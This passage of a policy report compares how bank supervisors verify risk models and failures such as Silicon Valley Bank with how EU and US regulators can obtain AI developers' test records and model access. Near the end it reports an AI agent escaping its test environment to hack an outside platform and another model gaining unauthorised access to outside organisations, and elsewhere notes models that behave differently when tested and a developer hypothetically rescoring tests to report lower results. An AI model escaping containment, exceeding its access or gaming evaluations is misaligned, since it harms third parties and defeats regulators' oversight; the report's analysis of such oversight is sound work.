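Secrecy is worth its drawbacks only if examiners learn or achieve something they could not with public data alone. The best natural experiment comes from savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which were mortgage lenders with their own federal supervisors. In 1983 the supervisory office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved, and examinations in the district fell from 261 a year to 173.

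*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats this gap in oversight as a natural experiment, because the thrifts had not caused it. It compares the district's thrifts with others that kept their examiners. The affected thrifts took more risk and failed more often. The extra risk-taking is stronger evidence than the failures, which are hard to attribute to the gap alone because oil prices collapsed in 1986 and devastated the Texas economy.

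*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares ordinary banks that received different amounts of supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors spend extra hours on the largest few banks in each, so a bank can get more attention simply because its neighbours are small. The study matched these top-ranked banks with similar ones that ranked lower in districts with bigger rivals. The more closely watched banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings, but they grew as fast and were as profitable as the others. The comparison depends on matching the banks well, because supervisors did not assign the extra hours at random.

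How strict the examiner is also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state examiners at the same banks, using the fixed schedule on which many state-chartered banks alternate between the two. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed. The examiners had the same rules and much the same records, so access alone did not determine what they concluded.

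Other studies show how quickly the information goes out of date. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model built from public call reports. The model usually predicted failure better once a rating was more than about two quarters old. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, similarly found that supervisors' ratings predicted a bank's later performance less well than stock and bond markets did, unless an inspection had been recent. An inspector's findings about a frontier model would probably go out of date even faster.

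More recent research is more favorable to examiners. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides about two papers, reports that ratings mostly reflect public data but that examiners add insight of their own, especially when they visit a bank or work near it. Supervisors typically spot troubled banks before they fail. Stricter supervision makes banks admit losses sooner and lowers the cost of failures to the insurance fund, but it also tightens credit. According to the slides, both papers mostly cover problems that built up slowly, and the next crisis may look different.

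All of this evidence supports examination, and the examinations were secret in every case. None of these studies compares secret examination with public examination, so they can't show that secrecy helped. Secrecy also makes the research hard to check. Federal Reserve System staff wrote both the thrift study and the study of supervisors' hours, and an outsider would need confidential records to repeat the study of supervisors' hours.

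### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank whose federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had extensive records of its weaknesses. It had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On March 8 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

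Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The reviewers blamed the bank's directors and managers first. They also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and did not do enough about the problems they identified.

The supervisory file shows that Federal Reserve supervisors were slow to act on problems at Silicon Valley Bank. In November 2021 they issued six findings about its liquidity management but continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. In August 2022 they lowered its management rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, which was still unfinished when the bank failed. In November 2022 they told the bank that its interest-rate modelling was unreliable. They were also planning to lower its market-risk rating. When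 it collapsed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

Those steps were all confidential, so depositors and other outsiders did not know that examiners had repeatedly criticised the bank and had not yet made it change. They could have seen the losses, because the bank's accounts for the end of 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on securities it intended to keep, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. If the examiners' findings had been made public in 2022, the run might have started then, or the bank might have raised capital while it still could, but there is no way to tell which.

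The public learned about the findings because the Federal Reserve chose to include formerly confidential supervisory information in the April 2023 report, as a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) notes. The Federal Reserve's inspector general published a separate review that September. Federal law requires such a review whenever a failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount. AI has no equivalent event that would reliably make a regulator's files public. A model more dangerous than its developer claimed might do no visible harm for years.

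Why supervisors waited is still disputed. Barr's review partly attributed the delay to the looser approach that followed a 2018 banking law, concluding that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision", as quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had long wanted an outside inquiry. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, Fed staff had done the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope, so the Fed hired a firm called Starling to look again.

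Bowman (2026) announced the first results of a new review in September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. Supervisors knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the failure. The reviewers blamed a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and confusion over who had authority to decide. They concluded that the 2018 changes were not to blame.

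That last finding deserves some caution because the Federal Reserve had not released the full report, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history" and had earlier objected to Starling's connections with Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. The preliminary report also mainly assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so it is not new evidence. Still, both reviews found that supervisors had the information and acted too late.

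Bowman later added that the bank received 54 formal findings between 2019 and its failure, none of which addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This seems to conflict with the 2023 review, which describes findings on liquidity and interest-rate modelling. The two accounts may differ on what counts as addressing a core risk. In the findings the review describes, supervisors criticised the bank's plans, tests and models but did not order it to hold fewer long-term bonds or find steadier depositors. An AI inspector could make the same mistake by filing dozens of complaints about a developer's testing paperwork without challenging its decision to release the model.

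The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports that let examiners take unresolved concerns straight to senior officials. Amit Seru, who co-wrote *Inconsistent Regulators*, doubts that such reforms go far enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Bank Supervision*, published in Arabic, Seru (2026) argues that the bank failed more because supervisors lacked the will to act than because they lacked information. An examiner who acts and is wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers, while one who waits may find that the problem goes away or that nobody can say whose fault it was. He wants software to flag worsening risks so that supervisors who choose to wait must explain why. He also thinks the wider sharing that the OCC and FDIC have proposed could put pressure on supervisors to act in time.

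## How do financial supervisors check a bank's own risk models?

Banks with large trading businesses use their own models to estimate how much they could lose, and the estimate determines how much capital they must hold. A lower estimate means less capital and usually a better return for shareholders, so a bank has an incentive to produce a low one. An AI developer that tests its own model against a limit it set itself has much the same incentive.

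A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use a model this way, and the supervisor must then keep checking whether the results are reliable. It can compare the bank's forecasts with its later gains and losses, which requires only a few numbers a day. It can have many banks run their models on the same hypothetical investments, which reveals the models' outputs but not how they work. It can also send inspectors to examine the model, the data behind it and the staff who run it.

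### Comparing forecasts with results

The usual forecast is value at risk, or VaR. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level is claiming that it will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Backtesting means counting the days with bigger losses, which are called exceptions.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets standards that national authorities then write into their own rules. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tells supervisors to count a bank's exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, or about a year. A sound 99% model should average 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions. Luck moves the number around, and if each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

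P(k) = (number of ways to choose k days out of 250) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

This gives a sound model an 8.1% chance of no exceptions in a year, 20.5% of one, 25.7% of two, 21.5% of three and 13.4% of four. Those add up to 89.2%, so a sound model will have five or more exceptions about 11% of the time. A bad model with a true exception rate of 2%, twice what the bank claims, still has a 43.9% chance of four or fewer exceptions.

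No cut-off flags most bad models without also flagging many good ones. The Committee therefore divided the results into green, yellow and red zones, which is why people call this the "traffic light" test. The probabilities below come from the Committee's figures.

| True exception rate | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
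| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Although a red result is strong evidence against a model, a green result does little to show that the model is accurate. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, the Committee's method would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions would have fewer than 15 only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the bank may have changed both its model and its business by then.

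The supervisor's response depends on the zone. Under the 1996 text, a bank normally multiplied its model's estimate by at least three to get its capital requirement. Five exceptions added 0.4 to the multiplier, and ten added 1. In the yellow zone, the burden was on the bank to show that its model was sound if it wanted to avoid the increase. The bank could argue, for instance, that markets had suddenly become more volatile, which was a better explanation than a calculation error.

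The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same zones but renames yellow as amber and applies different multipliers. It also makes some kinds of evasion harder. If a bank can't produce its forecast or its profit figure for a day, that day counts as an exception, and the bank must explain every exception in writing. The bank must also calculate its daily profit or loss in two ways, once as it happened and once as if the bank had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The supervisor uses whichever gives more exceptions. Without the second calculation, a trader can hide a wrong forecast by selling a bad position during the day.

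Exceptions are rare, so counting them ignores most of the year's data. The current standard adds a test that uses every day. It compares the profit or loss that the risk model calculates for each trading desk with the figure from the desk's own pricing system. To get a green result, the two series must have a rank correlation above 0.80 over 250 days, and their cumulative distributions must differ by less than 0.09 at every point. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest difference is above 0.12, the desk must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of the model. The test can expose a model that leaves out an important risk, even in a calm year.

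### Giving every bank the same portfolio

Supervisors can't easily use backtesting to compare two banks, because the banks hold different investments. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes technical rules for banks, therefore has banks run their own models on the same hypothetical portfolios. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks from 13 countries and 168 portfolios.

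The exercise starts with a check that the banks have understood the question. They entered the imaginary positions on January 30, 2025, and reported what each was worth at 5:30 p.m. on February 6. If a bank's price was far from the other banks' prices, its national supervisor looked into it and could ask for a new price. The banks calculated their risks only after this check.

The EBA measures how much banks disagree about a portfolio's risk by subtracting the lower quartile of their estimates from the upper quartile and dividing the result by the sum of the two. If the middle half of the banks put a portfolio's VaR between $86,000 and $114,000, the spread is 28 ÷ 200, or 14%, which was the average for ordinary VaR in 2025. At that spread, the bank at the top of the range reports about a third more risk than the bank at the bottom, for identical holdings.

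Results varied more for measures that are harder to estimate. The average spread was 27% for stressed VaR, which measures the same portfolio using data from a past crisis, and 43% for the incremental risk charge, which estimates losses if bond issuers default or are downgraded. At 43%, the upper quartile is two and a half times the lower. The average spread was about 21% for a rough measure of the capital that banks would need.

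Some of the disagreement had nothing to do with risk modelling. The spread in the banks' prices for foreign-exchange instruments fell from 19% to 3% in a year, mainly because the EBA explained more clearly how to record one type of contract. Banks also choose different crisis periods for stressed VaR, as the rules allow, and those that chose the same period agreed more closely.

The EBA also asks each bank for a little more data, a year of daily profits and losses on the imaginary portfolios, and uses it to calculate VaR itself by a single method. The results usually varied less than the banks' own figures, so the choice of method explains part of the disagreement. The remaining variation comes from things like risks that some models leave out.

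The spread for ordinary VaR has fallen from 27% in 2021 to 14%. Clearer instructions from the EBA account for some of the fall, but the EBA also thinks the 2021 figure was high because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Calmer markets may therefore explain part of the fall.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are accurate. Nobody knows the right answer for a hypothetical portfolio, so the EBA can only identify banks whose results differ from their peers'. If all 43 models omitted the same risk, the spread would be small and the exercise would look like a success. The exercise gives supervisors a list of banks to question. According to the EBA (2026), supervisors judged most of the deviations justified.

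The EBA will skip the internal-model part of the exercise in 2026 because it expects most of these banks to switch to a standardised calculation for market risk. With a standardised calculation, the regulator imposes a formula instead of verifying each bank's own measurement. This loses some accuracy because a common formula fits no bank perfectly. Even under the main part of that formula, the banks' results had an average spread of 8%.

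### Sending inspectors to read the model

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, many people suspected that banks' capital requirements differed for reasons unrelated to risk, and that the banks' models were too opaque for anyone to tell. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes a project, begun in 2016, that carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. It covered nearly all the market-risk models at the banks the ECB supervises directly. There were too many credit-risk models to review them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, based partly on earlier EBA benchmarking.

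The ECB spent more than a year preparing for the inspections. It wrote standard data requests, a common set of inspection methods, and a guide to how it understood the law. The inspections ran from spring 2017 to the end of 2019. After each one, experts from the ECB and from a country not involved in it checked the draft report, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings.

The inspectors made over 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as high or very high severity. Many concerned details that no outside test would reveal. For example, most banks estimated VaR from about 250 past days. The worst 1% of 250 days is two and a half days, so a bank must choose between the second-worst loss, the third-worst or something in between. Of the 31 banks with market-risk models, eight used a definition that led to lower capital than the ECB's suggested approach, and eight used a stricter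 one. Of the 19 models that cover defaults, 11 put the chance of default below 0.01% for some borrowers, typically governments with top ratings.

The ECB inspected the backtesting itself and made 159 findings about how the 31 banks carried it out. Some banks had no proper definition of a trading day, or had no profit figure for certain dates. Many failed to remove fees and commissions from their results as the rules require. Fees arrive steadily whatever the market does, so leaving them in can make a loss look too small to count as an exception, and a supervisor who sees only the daily numbers cannot detect this.

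The ECB issued or prepared 253 formal decisions, and 74% of them restricted how a bank could use a model, for example by requiring it to add a margin to its estimates. These restrictions applied immediately if a fault in the model had led the bank to hold too little capital, but the bank usually had a year or more to fix the fault.

The ECB expected the review to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets scaled by how risky they are, and capital requirements are a percentage of them. At the basic 8% minimum, this increase would raise required capital by about €22 billion. The banks' main capital ratio, which compares their best-quality capital with these assets, fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

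That is good evidence that inspection finds things the other methods miss, but it doesn't mean that the banks had hidden €275 billion of risk. The figure includes ordinary model changes that the ECB approved during the same visits. Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently for years or had never clarified them. The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, subject to the restrictions.

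### How JPMorgan changed its model in 2012

A bank can also defeat these checks by replacing the model. In January 2012, a JPMorgan unit in London held so many credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether companies can repay their debts, that it pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. Other traders nicknamed one of its staff the "London Whale" because of the size of his positions. At the end of the month the unit adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its holdings were no safer. The unit kept adding to those holdings, and they eventually cost the bank at least $6.2 billion.

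JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates where the modeller had meant to use their average, which probably halved the volatility in the calculation. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model after only limited backtesting. The OCC supervises JPMorgan's main bank and had resident examiners there, and a US Senate subcommittee criticised it for failing to question the model.

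Backtesting would have been slow to help. It takes months to build up enough exceptions to reach the yellow zone. The zones also depend only on the number of exceptions, so a loss of ten times the forecast counts the same as one just above it. The test also relies on honestly reported profits and losses. In July 2012, JPMorgan cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after finding evidence that cast doubt on how the traders had valued their positions.

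The hypothetical AI developer with a limit of 22 hazardous tasks could do something similar. If its model completed 26, it could tighten the marking guide, rerun the test and report 20. An inspector who saw only the final test would find nothing wrong. Regulators can guard against this by requiring notice of any change of method, with results from both the old and new methods. The current Basel standard partly does this by requiring a bank to supply a year of test results before its supervisor approves a model.

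### The American guidance of 2026

US supervisors responded to the 2008 crisis with guidance in 2011 on how banks should manage their models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who did not build a model, and who have the standing to be heard, should try to find its faults. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the guidance in April 2026.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text still covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They said they would ask the public for information about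 banks' use of AI.

Bowman (2026) said in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that rules for ordinary statistical models suited large language models badly, but criticizes the agencies for removing them without a replacement. Even so, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) relays a Reuters report that examiners now bring up AI in every routine examination, with questions about human review and emergency shutdown.

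All of this concerns banks that use AI and gives bank supervisors no authority over the companies that build it. Still, the supervisors with the most experience of checking other people's models decided that their existing guidance did not fit these AI models, which is a poor sign for anyone who hopes to hand AI oversight to financial regulators.

### What carries over to AI

Backtesting works because a bank produces a result every trading day. Some AI incidents happen often enough to be checked the same way. Before releasing a coding agent, a developer could forecast how many serious unauthorised actions it would take per million sessions, and an inspector could later compare the forecast with the logs. The rule that a missing day counts against the bank would also be worth copying, because it removes the benefit of losing an unfavourable record.

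Catastrophes don't happen daily, so a developer's risk estimate is hard to check against its record. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance per year that its models cause a disaster, but the true figure is 1%. Ten years without a disaster would still have a 90% probability, compared with 99% if the estimate were right. A regulator would learn almost nothing from that clean record, and waiting for a more informative one would be reckless.

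*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) argues that judging a firm by results makes sense only when the regulator can observe the outcome and trace it to the firm, and when the harm can be reversed or compensated with money. For catastrophic harm, Juneja and Sane would regulate the firm's methods instead. They also doubt that inspecting AI models is much use, but they are considering banks that rent a model from someone else. A frontier developer has the model, training records and test logs on its own systems, so inspectors would have far more to examine.

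A common test would be somewhat difficult to apply to frontier AI. The EBA gives banks the exact portfolios beforehand, and a bank's risk model produces the same number whether or not a supervisor will see it. AI test questions have to stay secret, and some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. There are also few frontier developers, so the middle half of them might be two or three companies. A regulator could still learn from the foreign-exchange example and settle details such as the number of attempts and the tools allowed before comparing scores.

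Inspection is the method best suited to AI, but it is slow. The ECB took nearly three years to complete its visits and often gave banks more than a year to correct a fault. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Inspecting the developer's testing methods would probably be more useful, because they change less often than its models. The ECB's inspectors also had detailed legal requirements to check each model against, and someone would need to write similar requirements for AI before inspections could begin.

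Bank supervisors also have the advantage of an adjustable capital requirement. If they only partly trust a bank's risk model, they can raise the requirement a little and let the bank keep operating while they investigate. A decision about whether to release an AI model leaves less room for such adjustment. The nearest equivalent would be to limit who can use the model, or which of its capabilities are enabled, until the developer supplies the missing evidence.

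## What can regulators already demand from AI developers?

The European Union gives officials a stronger legal right to AI developers' unpublished records than the United States or Britain does. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, directly supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines. California and New York have passed narrower laws that give officials summaries and incident reports. The US federal government and Britain test unreleased models by agreement with developers but cannot require developers to allow it.

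### Requests for documents in the EU

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to write. For the most capable models, this includes a description of the developer's evaluation methods and their results. The Commission can also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act.

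The required documentation resembles a longer system card. The Commission would have to request transcripts, run logs and marking sheets as additional information and explain why it wanted them. That should be easy to explain, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to assess and reduce any serious risks they pose across the EU, and an official can't judge that work from its conclusions alone. For the hypothetical developer that reported 20 completed tasks against a limit of 22, the Commission could ask for the records of every run, including an unreported one that scored 26. Courts may eventually have to settle how much a developer can withhold as unnecessary.

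Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so leaving out the run that scored 26 could bring the same fine as lying about it.

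A fine deters omissions only if the Commission has some chance of noticing them, and they are difficult to notice without a ledger of test runs. Article 91 also doesn't require developers to preserve every log, so some of the evidence may no longer exist when the Commission requests it.

### The reports developers send before a release

The AI Office receives some test data without having to ask. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff.

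Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a model report when it puts a new frontier model on the EU market. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. It also includes the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen pairs of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more examples later.

Those examples are raw evidence, which regulators elsewhere do not routinely get, but five are too few to check a score. Suppose the developer's graders had wrongly failed five of the 100 answers, so the true score was 25, above the limit. A random sample of five transcripts would include none of these errors about 77% of the time. An inspector would have to read 45 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer also chooses the sample, whereas a bank examiner chooses which loan files to open.

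Signatories must also report serious incidents. Kodama and Chen list deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports must explain the chain of events and the root cause, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Code also calls for independent evaluators for most new frontier models and recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release.

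A developer that breaks the Code faces no separate fine, because the fines are for breaches of the Act. But companies that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, may get more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote.

### Access to the model itself

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can test a model as well as review documents about it. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then test the model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation but is not required. Article 92 is closer to an investigative power than to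 routine supervision, since examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) need no comparable reason to inspect a bank's records.

The Commission set out what "access" can mean in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, says that it may include:

- the programming interface through which software sends the model requests
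- the source code
- the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves
- the computing infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while it is working
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The fullest form of this access is white-box access, which lets an inspector see and change all of a model's internals. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be, so a developer can't comply by providing one too slow to run thousands of tests. Developers also may not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation. But the Commission must ask only for access appropriate to its purpose, so it probably couldn't demand the weights to check something it could learn from the model's ordinary answers.

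Under the regulation, the Commission may require the developer to switch off any system that records what officials do with the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the developer could read the officials' test questions in its logs and train its next model to handle them. But developers also use access logs for security, so if someone copied the weights while logging was off, the theft would be harder to trace.

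All of this gives officials access to the model, but they would still need Article 91 to get the developer's records of its own tests. Suppose the developer reported that the model completed 20 of the 100 laboratory tasks, and officials ran the same tasks and it completed 26. The higher score would be a good reason to doubt that the model was safe, but the difference might come from better elicitation. Officials would need the developer's settings and transcripts to tell whether it had misreported its score.

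Article 92 is also limited to evaluations. Earlier in 2026 the EU was demanding access to Anthropic's Mythos model for European cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Mythos can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. Article 92 would have been a poor basis for that demand, even if the Commission could already have enforced it, because it does not entitle Europe's defenders to use the model as a tool.

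### Independent experts and emergency orders

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary public procurement. The developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment. This resembles Britain's skilled-person reviews of financial firms, except that the Commission always makes the appointment.

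To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company, and any contracts with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise because few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and many of them learned how by working with developers. A ban would leave the Commission choosing among people with less experience. The risk of being too lenient is that developers' regular partners would judge them on the regulator's behalf.

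The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security. The Commission can dismiss any expert who fails to do so or whose independence is in serious doubt.

The Commission can order urgent interim measures before completing a full case, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, so an alarming evaluation result might not be enough by itself. But the duty to reduce serious risks is broad enough that such a result would often suggest a breach.

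A fine takes longer, since the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, but each request for information or model access restarts this period. The total limit is ten years, which court proceedings can extend. Evaluation records from several models ago might therefore matter in such a case, so developers have some reason to keep them.

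### Office inspections stop short of the model

Bank examiners can walk into a bank and question its staff. The AI Office gained a similar power in July 2026, but it applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A system is a product built on a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's models.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, gives the AI Office new powers and sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. To supervise these systems, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files. The police can help if the company resists. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve all the data and documents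 needed to assess its compliance, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make it comply.

Articles 91 and 92, which govern models, give regulators no power to enter premises, question staff on site or order developers to preserve records. An inspector would want these powers to check whether a developer had disclosed every test run. In the hypothetical case, an engineer might remember the run that scored 26 even if the company's written answer left it out.

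A system inspection could still uncover records about the underlying model. The Omnibus allows officials to use what they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the amended AI Act includes the rules on models, so officials could arguably use those records in a case about the model. A developer would probably reply that the AI Office had used its power over systems to get around the limits of its power over models. Location is another obstacle, because the right of entry covers premises in the EU and the largest US developers do much of their testing in the US. Officials may, however, examine relevant data on any medium.

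### How the EU protects what it collects

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges everyone who applies the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, officials may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it properly, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation", and US bank supervisors make much the same argument for candour.

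*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graded arrangement in which "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality". Authorities get the technical documentation, companies that build on a model get the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content. This lets the Commission see a dangerous test question without anyone publishing it.

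The duty to delete has no close parallel in US bank supervision, where the OCC may hold an examination report for decades. Deletion limits the damage from a breach like the one that hit the OCC's email in 2025, but it also makes later checks harder. The older transcripts might already be deleted when an inspector wants to compare a developer's grading of a new model with its grading two years earlier, or when a public inquiry investigates why officials missed a danger.

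EU secrecy rules have exceptions. When the Commission moves to fine a company, the company has a right to see the evidence. If the file contains another firm's secrets, the Commission can limit access to the full documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may have to read them at the Commission's premises. The Commission can also release information over its owner's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving at least a week's notice.

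### The first EU requests

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. It sent the first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

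The companies probably had to answer the requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although it can be fined for a false reply. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple and compulsory requests. The developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

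By then the AI Office had more urgent questions. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that developers should get "their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

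Accounts differ on when the formal requests first covered the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests about them after finding the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the first requests concerned outside testing and monitoring, and that specific questions about the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6. ECO's account is probably more reliable on timing because it quotes her at length on the sequence.

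Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests and filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. It now wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, even a truthful answer could be incomplete, and the Commission would need the underlying logs to find what the developer had missed.

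The public accounts describe questions about practices and incidents, but none mentions a demand for evaluation transcripts or model access. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Evaluation records often date from that period. A developer that later released the model would find it hard to rely on the exclusion, but one that kept a dangerous model for its own use might be able to.

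### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 partly covers that gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Kodama and Chen, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained at least one model with 10^26 or more computing operations.

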